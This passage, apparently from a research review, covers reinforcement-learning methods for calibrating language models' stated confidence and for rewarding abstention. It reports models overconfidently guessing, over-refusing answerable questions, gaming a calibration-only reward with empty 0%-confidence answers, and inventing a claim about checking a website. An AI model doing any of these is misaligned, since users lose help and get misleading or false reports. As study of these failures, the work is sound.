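When rewards do depend on stated confidence, training also suffers from a lack of variety, because models rarely state low confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* therefore proposes a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, with training examples spread across the whole range of confidence. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong answers, but it learns to imitate the reasoning only from correct ones.

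### What the comparison says about imitation

The supervised models answered directly and the GRPO models reasoned first, so the probabilities of their answer tokens measured different things. Without reasoning, the probabilities can be spread over several plausible options. A model trained by imitation to reason before answering might put just as much probability on its answer as the GRPO models did, so we can't attribute the whole difference in ECE to the reward.

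The study also can't show whether a correctness reward would damage good calibration, because all the starting models were already overconfident.

Gao criticised training models to copy the behaviour of better-informed people. The supervised training here differs because its labels were right answers, which made the log loss a proper scoring rule for correctness. As in the GPT-4 test, the GRPO models had no way to ask for help or decline to answer, so their overconfidence doesn't contradict Gao's claim about rewards.

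### Making the answer token less certain after mistakes

Yaldiz and colleagues repaired the training by using a supervised loss for the answer token, while GRPO still trains the reasoning. The loss pushes the probability of a right answer towards 100%, but if the answer was wrong, it pushes all the options towards equal probability. The researchers didn't push a wrong answer any lower than that, because the model might then print a different answer from the one its reasoning supports.

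The repair lowered the ECE in all 12 comparisons with ordinary GRPO, by up to 8.4 points. For the largest model, the ECE fell from 0.148 to 0.106 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.107 to 0.071 on moderation. Accuracy stayed within 3 points of GRPO's, sometimes above and sometimes below. Supervised training still gave a lower ECE than the repair in nine of the 12 comparisons.

One reason for the remaining error may be the loss itself, which is lowest at a confidence somewhat above the true one. If an answer has probability p of being right and there are K options, the best probability for the answer token is

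p + (1 − p)/K

For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, this gives 68% with five options and 80% with two, so the built-in overconfidence is largest for the two labels "safe" and "unsafe".

Adjusting the probabilities after training sometimes worked as well. The researchers used isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve from confidence to accuracy on a separate set of answers. On XSTest, this cut the ECE of the largest GRPO model from 0.135 to 0.016, while the repaired model with the same adjustment reached 0.035. But for the smallest model, the ECE was 0.128 for GRPO with the adjustment alone and 0.072 with both the repair and the adjustment.

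### Rising confidence on mathematics problems

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, tracked the confidence of Qwen3-8B as they trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems, with the model's built-in long reasoning mode switched off. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. The paper doesn't make clear whether this was stated confidence or a measure based on token probabilities.

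In its results on five mathematics tests, the average ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.435 before training to 0.372 afterwards, but accuracy also rose, from 46.4% to 57.4%. On the same estimate as before, average stated confidence rose by about 5 points. The average AUROC of stated confidence fell from 0.609 to 0.532, so it became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of the probability-based measure also fell, from 0.796 to 0.749.

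To show that the lower ECE was misleading, Ma and colleagues also calculated a positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. This error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 on average for the probability-based measure. These values are hard to interpret, because leaving out some of the bins used for the ECE can't make the error larger than the ECE, yet the ECE after training was only 0.248. The fall in AUROC is better evidence that the confidence became less informative.

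### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that improving accuracy and improving calibration require opposite changes to an overconfident model. Let R be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let φ be the confidence of the response. If right responses tend to have higher confidence, then making them more common also raises average confidence, which is already too high. They calculate that the overlap between the two gradients (the directions in which training would have to change the model) is

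−k · Cov(R, φ)

where k is positive and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when confidence and correctness tend to rise together. The overlap is therefore negative, meaning that a step towards accuracy is a step away from calibration.

However, this calculation leaves out the effect of higher accuracy on the gap between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gets half its answers right, with 95% confidence in the right ones and 85% in the wrong ones. Its average confidence is 90%, which is 40 points too high. If training replaces wrong answers with right ones in 1% of all cases, accuracy rises by 1 point and average confidence by 0.1 points, so the gap shrinks to 39.1 points.

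With the missing term included, and calibration error measured as the squared gap between average confidence c and accuracy a, the overlap becomes

2(c − a) · (Var(R) − Cov(R, φ))

The variance of R is a(1 − a), and its covariance with confidence is a(1 − a) times the difference in average confidence between right and wrong responses. That difference can't exceed 1, so the overlap is never negative for an overconfident model. This agrees with the measurements, in which GRPO raised confidence but lowered the ECE. The original argument helps explain why confidence rises, but not why a developer would have to give up accuracy to get better calibration.

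### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Whether or not the gradients conflict, giving the answer and the confidence separate rewards worked well in practice. The method, called DCPO, has the model write its reasoning and answer first and a confidence between 0 and 1 afterwards. A binary correctness reward trains only the first part. A second reward trains only the confidence:

−|stated confidence − target|

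The target is the average of the response's own correctness (1 or 0) and the share of correct answers among eight responses to the same question. The table compares the results with those of ordinary GRPO and RLCR, the reward by Damani and colleagues that combines correctness and calibration. All figures are for stated confidence.

| Training | Accuracy, five tests | ECE, five tests | AUROC, MATH-500 |
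|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.566 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.475 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.782 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.861 |

DCPO preserved the accuracy of ordinary GRPO training, which reached 60.4% when models didn't have to state their confidence. When the two rewards weren't separated, DCPO's accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258. On three programming tests, DCPO cut the average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

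The evidence that a combined reward lowers accuracy is weaker. On AIME 2024, RLCR scored 32.8% and GRPO 40.0%, a difference of only about two problems in 30. On MATH-500, a larger test, RLCR scored 90.2%, the same as DCPO and slightly more than GRPO with stated confidence.

DCPO's confidence reward also isn't a proper scoring rule, although Ma and colleagues support it with a theorem that assumes one. Suppose six in ten responses to a question are right and the model can't tell which. The target is 0.8 for a right response and 0.3 for a wrong one. The model's average error is 0.20 if it always states 0.8, but 0.24 if it states the true chance of 0.6. A version that used only the group's accuracy as its target avoids this problem, but its average ECE was higher, at 0.209. Its target is the same for every response to a question, so the model can't learn from it which responses are better.

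Ma and colleagues found that DCPO's stated confidence was spread across the whole scale, but a later paper, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), found that it clustered on a few values shared by right and wrong answers, as it did with GRPO and RLCR. The later paper proposes CREDO, which reads confidence directly from the model instead of having it write a number, so training can adjust the confidence through its gradient without relying on a reward for sampled numbers. With CREDO, accuracy and calibration improved together in mathematics and programming, which is further evidence that the two don't have to conflict.

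### Reasoning models that state their confidence better

In other experiments, models trained to reason at length stated their confidence with better calibration. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six such models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families. Each model answered questions from six datasets and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The exact count is uncertain because two of the reasoning models have identical figures on all six datasets, which suggests a copying error.

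The table compares the ECE of three models in the Qwen2.5 family after different stages of training, with accuracy in brackets. R1-Distill was trained to imitate reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning. OR1-Preview is R1-Distill after further training with reinforcement learning.

| Model | TriviaQA | NonambigQA | SuperGPQA, non-mathematical |
|---|---|---|---|
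| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.129 (72%) | 0.297 (52%) | 0.431 (33%) |
| R1-Distill | 0.042 (73%) | 0.195 (49%) | 0.245 (40%) |
| OR1-Preview | 0.052 (74%) | 0.219 (47%) | 0.186 (43%) |

Most of the improvement was already present after imitation. Higher accuracy can't explain the improvement on TriviaQA and NonambigQA, two sets of factual questions where accuracy changed little. The later reinforcement learning slightly worsened ECE on these two sets and improved it on the harder SuperGPQA questions.

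Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the models write while reasoning, such as alternative answers and second thoughts. When they removed these from R1-Distill's reasoning and kept only the steps that led to its answer, its ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161. Removing the part where it assessed its own confidence raised the ECE only to 0.063. They also gave GLM-4, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, three examples of this exploratory style. Its ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, without further training.

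These findings are compatible with the swapped-reasoning experiment. After a chain such as "it could be Pericles, but Cleisthenes seems more likely", the answer token is nearly certain, but a model asked for its confidence can use the phrase "seems more likely". However, using ten labelled confidence levels helped. When the models wrote a number directly, R1-Distill's ECE on TriviaQA was 0.184, hardly better than Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.195.

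The difference between stated confidence and token probabilities can't explain everything, because Ma and colleagues found that stated confidence also became less informative under GRPO. Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*, found the opposite when they compared two reasoning models before and after further reinforcement learning. For both models, the ECE of stated confidence fell on all four of their reasoning benchmarks. Higher accuracy doesn't explain the larger model's improvement on competition mathematics, where its accuracy fell from 65.7% to 51.3% while its ECE fell from 0.240 to 0.183 and its AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.928.

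One possible explanation is the length and style of the reasoning. Ma and colleagues began with a model in its non-reasoning mode and limited responses to 3,000 tokens during training. The models that Zeng and colleagues tested had already learned to reason at length and could write up to 32,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning may improve stated confidence when it makes a model check alternatives more often, and worsen it when the reasoning is short and one-sided. No experiment here varied the length of reasoning while keeping the model and reward the same. Even if the explanation is right, the better calibration is a side effect of rewarding correct answers.

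On factual questions, the models that reasoned at length admitted ignorance much less often. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) links this change to correctness rewards, but counts by Zeng and colleagues suggest that most of it happens earlier, when models learn reasoning by imitation. On two factual tests, the larger instruction-tuned model left 2,492 questions unanswered, compared with 76 for the model trained by imitation and 63 after further reinforcement learning. The corresponding counts for the smaller models were 1,136, 102 and 103. A binary correctness reward does not encourage a model to admit ignorance again, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong guess.

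## Rewards that let a model decline to answer

Right-or-wrong grading gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, declining is never a model's best response, whatever probability it assigns to each possible answer being correct.

They found that nine of ten widely used tests of language models give no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, grades on a ten-point scale, but its rubric may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up fact. The *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), gives an example from SimpleQA. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which declines more often and makes far fewer errors.

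### A penalty that sets the required confidence

Kalai and colleagues propose giving each question a confidence threshold, t, and stating the scoring in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The average reward for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. (The 2025 paper prints 2, which is the penalty for a threshold of two thirds.) A model that is 60% likely to be right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, so it should decline. At 80% it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it should answer. Setting t to 0 gives the binary correctness reward again.

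Some school exams have long worked this way, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT. The proposal is new in stating the penalty in every question and in applying the rule to mainstream tests, such as the programming test SWE-bench, instead of special tests for hallucination. Kalai and his co-authors later named these "open rubric" evaluations. If the penalty isn't stated, no single model can score best at every penalty level, because a model should guess less often when wrong answers are penalized more heavily.

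A model has behavioural calibration if, at every threshold t, it answers the questions on which its chance of being right is above t and declines the others. It doesn't have to state its confidence as a number. The decision is the same as in the earlier ask-or-guess example, except that the model declines instead of asking. This is as close as this research comes to the behaviour Gao described, but declining only avoids an error and can't supply a missing fact as asking can. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out context the model can't see, as when a user asks about "phones" and means landlines.

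Behavioural calibration can also conflict with the calibration that pretraining produces. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never makes anything up, because it looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. But their theorem implies that where facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model can avoid errors only if its output probabilities differ from those of its training text. Rewarding a model for declining may therefore improve its behavioural calibration while worsening the calibration it gained in pretraining.

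If a model declines the right questions, the accuracy of its remaining answers should rise, and at threshold t it should be at least t. A rise in refusals alone doesn't show this, because a model that declined at random could refuse more often without any change in accuracy. A model could pass the accuracy test by answering only the easiest questions, so the declined questions need checking too. If forced to answer them, the model should be right less than a fraction t of the time.

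### Refusing questions that have no answer

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how a correctness reward affects refusals. They trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 mathematics problems, instructing them to reply "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer. They tested the models on unanswerable questions, such as a word problem with a number missing. On one set of word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards. Refusals fell for every model on all three test sets, usually to 2% or less.

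The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini made by deleting a condition or making one vague. Only "I don't know" earned a reward on these problems. The table compares training with and without these unanswerable problems.

| Model | Refuses unanswerable mathematics | Refuses unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy on AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
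| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |

Accuracy fell most on AMC 2023, a set of 40 competition problems, and by at most 5 points on the other four mathematics tests. Losses were larger when half the training problems were unanswerable, and Llama's average accuracy on answerable problems dropped from about 36% to 25%.

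These results show that a reward can restore refusals, but not that the refusals depend on how likely the model is to be wrong. No one can solve a problem with a missing number, whereas Gao was concerned with questions that a better-informed person could answer. *I-CALM* (2026) draws the same distinction and notes that much of the research on declining covers only questions that a model should decline.

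The training reward did little to teach the other skill. On an answerable problem, "I don't know" scored zero, just like a wrong answer. Suppose 10% of problems were unanswerable and a model couldn't tell which ones. Refusing would earn 0.1 on average, and answering would earn 0.9p, where p is the model's chance of solving an answerable problem. Refusing would therefore earn more only when p was below about 11%.

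Shi and colleagues also don't report how often the models refused answerable questions. This matters most for factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99% of the unanswerable ones, but all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the model might have refused nearly any factual question.

### Separate rewards for right, declined and wrong

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on factual questions that do have answers. They used GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. For comparison, they trained a second model with a reward of −1 for both declining and answering wrongly.

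GRPO compares responses to the same question, so the middle reward for refusals matters most on questions the model keeps getting wrong. If a group contains only wrong answers and refusals, the two-way reward gives them all the same score and the model learns nothing from that group. The three-way reward scores refusals above wrong answers, which makes refusals more likely. When a group also contains right answers, those score highest, and Wei and colleagues found that refusals became less common in such groups as training went on.

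The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, the set of factual questions used for training, with retrieved documents in the prompt. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Two-way reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

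Here the three-way model declined more often when it was more likely to be wrong. If the two-way model had declined 24% of the questions at random, it would have got about 46% of all questions right. The three-way model got 56.6% right, so nearly all its extra refusals replaced wrong answers. On a subset of difficult questions that almost no method could answer, it declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong.

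Without retrieved documents, the loss of right answers was larger. Averaged over four sets of questions, Qwen2.5-7B got 28.6% right and 70.6% wrong with the two-way reward, compared with 18.6% and 12.9% with the three-way reward. Only about 15% of the answers it gave up would have been right, so declining them was the better choice at a threshold of 50%. The three-way reward was less successful on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions not used in training. Llama declined about three quarters of those questions, but only 34% of its remaining answers were right, so it would have scored higher by declining every question.

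Wei and colleagues also tried imitation, sampling 256 responses to each training question, changing the label to "I don't know" if none was right, and fine-tuning the model on the labels. On GSM8K's mathematics problems, this model declined 91.3% and solved 2.4%. The model trained on the three-way reward declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%, slightly more than before training. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how over-cautious imitation made the model, because fine-tuning on short factual answers had also damaged its mathematics. A model fine-tuned on ordinary answers solved only 16.3% of the same problems.

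### One penalty gives one threshold

A fixed penalty of λ for a wrong answer sets the threshold for answering at λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 1 gives 50% and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. As with the fixed penalty for asking in the earlier example, the model learns only whether its chance of being right is above or below the threshold, so a user who needs more caution would have to train another model.

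Wei and colleagues trained separate models with different rewards for declining to answer. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and declining earns d, then answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + d)/2.

| Reward for declining | Threshold | Declined | Right | Wrong | Right among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 15.4% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 68% |
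| 0 | 50% | 24.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 74% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 33.7% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 76% |

The model trained with a 75% threshold answered correctly 6.1 percentage points less often than the 50% model, and incorrectly 3.6 points less often. About 63% of the answers it dropped were therefore right, which falls between the two thresholds, as the rule predicts. Between the 25% and 50% models, only about 13% of the dropped answers were right, below the predicted range of 25% to 50%. These percentages are rough because they compare separate training runs.

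Wei and colleagues conclude that the neutral reward strikes the best balance, but their score also counts a refusal as 0, so it favours the model trained with that reward. If a refusal counts as half a point instead, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher, by 51.6 to 49.2. Which model is best depends on how harmful an error is, so a fixed penalty doesn't suit every use.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

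In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on many thresholds, using competition mathematics. For each training example, they drew the threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the prompt and applied the rule proposed by Kalai and colleagues.

The model declined more often as training progressed, but about equally often whatever threshold t the prompt gave. It declined too often even at t = 0, where declining can never earn more reward than answering, and the ratio of right to wrong answers didn't rise with t. Wu and colleagues attributed this failure to the difficulty of learning one strategy from constantly changing penalties.

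They then had the model state its confidence, and a program declined whenever that confidence was below t. The reward was the average of the threshold rule over all values of t, which amounts to a proper scoring rule. They also tried the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict the reward. When the reward is for correctness, this prediction estimates the chance of being right. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. With t at 0.5, a good decision means answering correctly or declining when the answer was wrong.

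| Source of confidence | Accuracy without declining | AUROC | Smoothed ECE | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, after training on correctness | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 | 38.8% |
| Stated, after training on the averaged reward | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 | 78.2% |
| Critic | 38.7% | 0.881 | 0.061 | 79.7% |

Refusing every problem would have been a good decision about 60% of the time, so both methods beat blanket refusal by a clear margin. The critic's low error shows that training on right-or-wrong rewards can produce a well-calibrated estimate of success, although that estimate comes from a separate network rather than from the model's written output.

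The skill transferred only partly to the factual questions in SimpleQA. Training on mathematics with the averaged reward raised the AUROC of stated confidence from the original model's 0.561 to 0.704. But the trained model answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, and it made good decisions about whether to answer only 54% of the time, while refusing every question would have scored 94%.

### Getting one model to follow the threshold

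*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the earlier failure to the training algorithm. GRPO subtracts the mean from each group's rewards and usually divides the result by their standard deviation. Suppose half of a group's answers are right and half wrong. At t = 0.5 the rewards are 1 and −1, and at t = 0.9 they are 1 and −9. Both pairs become 1 and −1 after GRPO's two steps, so the larger penalty has no effect. The penalty's size matters only in groups that mix right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and such groups were rare.

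Some of the signal can evidently survive, since Wei and colleagues used the same division and their models still declined at different rates. But each of those models was trained with one fixed reward, and none had to read a threshold from the prompt.

He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds, so that huge penalties wouldn't dominate training. For example, multiplying every reward by 1 − t gives 0.1 for a right answer and −0.9 for a wrong one at t = 0.9, and leaves the best decision unchanged. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and HotpotQA questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

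A single model can therefore adjust how often it refuses according to the stated risk. On competition mathematics, raising the threshold removed wrong answers much faster than right ones, but 81% accuracy is short of the 90% that the strictest prompt required. The model did worst on SimpleQA Verified, where it could correctly answer fewer than 5% of the questions. Its accuracy there was on average 38 points below the threshold, and under the researchers' score it again did worse than if it had refused every question.

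### When refusing everything pays

A high penalty for wrong answers can also lead a model to refuse every question. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions right but can't tell which ones. At t = 0.75, where a wrong answer loses 3 points, answering every question earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 per question, and refusing every question earns 0. The model then does best by always refusing, and a higher penalty doesn't help it tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

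Blanket refusal may also be hard to unlearn. If every response in a group is "I don't know", they all earn the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. A model that learned to refuse before it learned to recognise its errors could therefore keep refusing.

One precaution is to include training questions on which declining never brings a higher reward than answering. He and colleagues did this by setting the threshold to 0 in about a tenth of their training examples. Learning to decline cost their models almost no accuracy at that setting, which suits a user who wants an answer to everything. One model got 57.4% of all the test questions right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only on correctness. For a larger model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%.

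Others try to base the reward on the limits of the model's knowledge. *KARL* (2026) proposes such a reward, arguing that earlier rewards for declining reduce the number of right answers too much. It reports fewer false answers with no loss of accuracy. Wei and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They gave refusals a full point on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. On CRAG, right answers minus wrong answers came to 32.7 points, compared with 37.2 for the plain three-way reward. They suspect that the list of failed questions went out of date as the model learned.

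## Adding a Brier score to the correctness reward

When a model declines a question, it reveals only that its confidence is below some threshold. Damani and colleagues instead trained a model to answer every question and state its confidence as a number, q. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

R = a − (q − a)²

where a is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the binary correctness reward. The second subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence.

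### Why the honest number earns most

If an answer has probability p of being right, its average reward is p minus the expected Brier score given earlier:

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

Damani and colleagues prove that the average reward for any answer is highest when q equals p. They also prove that, among answers with honestly stated confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest average reward, because p² rises with p. The table shows the rewards for an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

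| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A binary correctness reward would average 0.70 in every row.

A model could achieve perfect calibration by answering with nonsense and stating 0% confidence. The second part of the theorem shows that the combined reward does not favor this strategy. Nonsense earns 0, while an answer with any chance p of being right has a higher expected reward if its stated confidence is calibrated. This holds only if the correctness reward is large enough. If a right answer earned only 0.5, the best expected reward would be p² − p/2, which is negative when p is between 0 and 50%, so nonsense would earn more than a real attempt. The theorem extends to any bounded proper scoring rule with a large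 enough correctness reward, but not to the log score, whose penalty is unbounded.

In the earlier example, where a model commits to a confidence before the random penalty for asking for help is drawn, the average reward was half the RLCR reward plus a constant. RLCR therefore gives a model the same incentive to estimate its own accuracy well as the option of asking for help did. This meets the condition in Gao's argument, because the reward now depends on the model's confidence.

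### Training on questions with missing paragraphs

Damani and colleagues started from the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs. They had removed both paragraphs containing the necessary facts from a third of the questions, and one of the two from another third. The model could therefore learn to notice when the text didn't support an answer.

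Training used GRPO with 32 responses per question, without a KL penalty and without dividing by the standard deviation. Each response contained reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. An extra reward, with the same weight as the calibration reward, encouraged this format.

For comparison, they trained a second copy of the model on the binary correctness reward alone. That copy had not been trained to state its confidence, so they added a sentence after its answer prompting it for a confidence number. They also trained a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier, using log loss, to predict which of the second copy's answers were right.

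The test used 1,000 HotpotQA questions, each with both key paragraphs present, and six datasets from outside the training domain. The last three columns of the table give averages over those six datasets.

| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
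| Correctness only, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 53.9% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness only, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Correctness-only training seems to improve the calibration of stated confidence on HotpotQA and damage it elsewhere. Average confidence, again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, rose from about 93% to nearly 100% on HotpotQA and by about the same amount elsewhere. Accuracy rose by 23 points on HotpotQA, more than confidence did, so the calibration error shrank. Elsewhere accuracy rose by less than a point, so the error grew.

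The pretrained model's stated confidence was already poorly calibrated before correctness-only training, so the training did not ruin good calibration there. Other researchers have found that how often a pretrained model gives an answer matches how often that answer is correct, but this experiment doesn't test whether the training damaged that match.

RLCR's stated confidences carried some information about individual answers. Its Brier score was 0.21 and its AUROC was 0.69, compared with about 0.24 and 0.5 for a model that stated 62% every time. That model would have an even lower ECE than RLCR's 0.03, so a low ECE alone does not show that the confidences are informative. The confidences carried more information on held-out questions with missing paragraphs, where the AUROC was 0.80 and the ECE 0.08.

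On a SimpleQA question about who won the Jerlov Award, an oceanography prize, in 2018, all three models gave a wrong name. The pretrained model stated 95% confidence, the model trained on correctness 100%, and the RLCR model 25%. The RLCR model's low confidence was appropriate, but part of its explanation was invented. Its analysis included the claim that the Oceanography Society's website gave no information about the winner, although the model had not looked at any website.

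### What an error of 0.21 means on other subjects

The average of 0.21 doesn't show that the errors go in opposite directions. The table orders the six outside datasets by the RLCR model's accuracy. GPQA contains multiple-choice science questions written by experts.

| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | ECE, untrained | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 12.1% | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.34 |
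| GPQA | 41.5% | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

The RLCR model was still far too confident on SimpleQA. It was underconfident on CommonsenseQA, since it got 91.3% of the answers right and overconfidence can therefore account for at most 0.087 of the calibration error. Its calibration error was smallest on TriviaQA, where it was about as accurate as on HotpotQA.

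This suggests that the model carried over a typical level of confidence from its training questions. If it had stated 62%, its HotpotQA accuracy, for every question in all six datasets, its average ECE would have been about 0.24, nearly as low as the actual 0.21. Most of the fall from 0.46 could therefore have come from the model being less confident overall. The AUROC of 0.68 is better evidence of transfer, because it shows that within a dataset the model still tended to state higher confidence for its right answers than for its wrong ones.

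Damani and colleagues point out that the good result for correctness-only training on CommonsenseQA is a coincidence. The model trained this way stated 85–100% confidence on every dataset, which happened to match its accuracy on CommonsenseQA.

### Which parts of the method mattered

RLCR uses a different reward from correctness-only training and also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-only model to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 when they stopped it from writing one. The reward therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and it still works when responses are less than half as long.

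They also tried a reward that gave 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. They then told the model never to decline and asked for its confidence. Its ECE was 0.31 and its AUROC was 0.61, which fits the earlier point that a model trained with one fixed threshold learns little about the rest of the confidence scale.

Training on 15,000 mathematics problems from the Big-Math dataset gave a similar pattern. Across three mathematics tests, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.39 before training, 0.26 after correctness-only training and 0.10 with RLCR. On five other datasets, the corresponding values were 0.45, 0.49 and 0.25. On the mathematics tests, however, the separate classifier matched RLCR's ECE and was better at distinguishing correct from incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67.

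Damani and colleagues found the RLCR model's written analyses of mathematics generic, so they first fine-tuned another copy on 500 analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. This raised the AUROC to 0.78 as well. But accuracy outside mathematics was only 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR, because the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a warning about this to the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

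The method also worked on OLMo-2-7B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.38 with correctness-only training and 0.09 with RLCR. The method worked less well on Qwen3-8B, where the ECE fell only from 0.36 to 0.23 and the AUROC was 0.58.

### Rewarding confidence without rewarding the answer

*Rewarding Doubt*, by Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (ICLR 2026), also trains stated confidence with a proper scoring rule, but includes no separate reward for a right answer. Damani and colleagues describe its reward as a clipped log score. Clipping treats a stated 0% or 100% as slightly less extreme, so the penalty stays finite. With a limit of 99%, for example, the penalty for complete confidence in a wrong answer would be −log 0.01, or about 4.6.

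The log score penalises overconfidence more steeply than the Brier score. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 99% confidence instead of 60% raises the average log penalty from 0.67 to 1.85, but the average Brier penalty only from 0.24 to 0.39.

Rewarding calibration alone encourages nonsense answers, which RLCR's correctness term rules out. Damani and colleagues further trained their correctness-trained model, using only the Brier score to reward whole responses. Accuracy fell to zero because the model gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence. When they applied the reward only to the analysis and the confidence, as the *Rewarding Doubt* researchers had suggested, accuracy stayed at 62.0%. The ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53.

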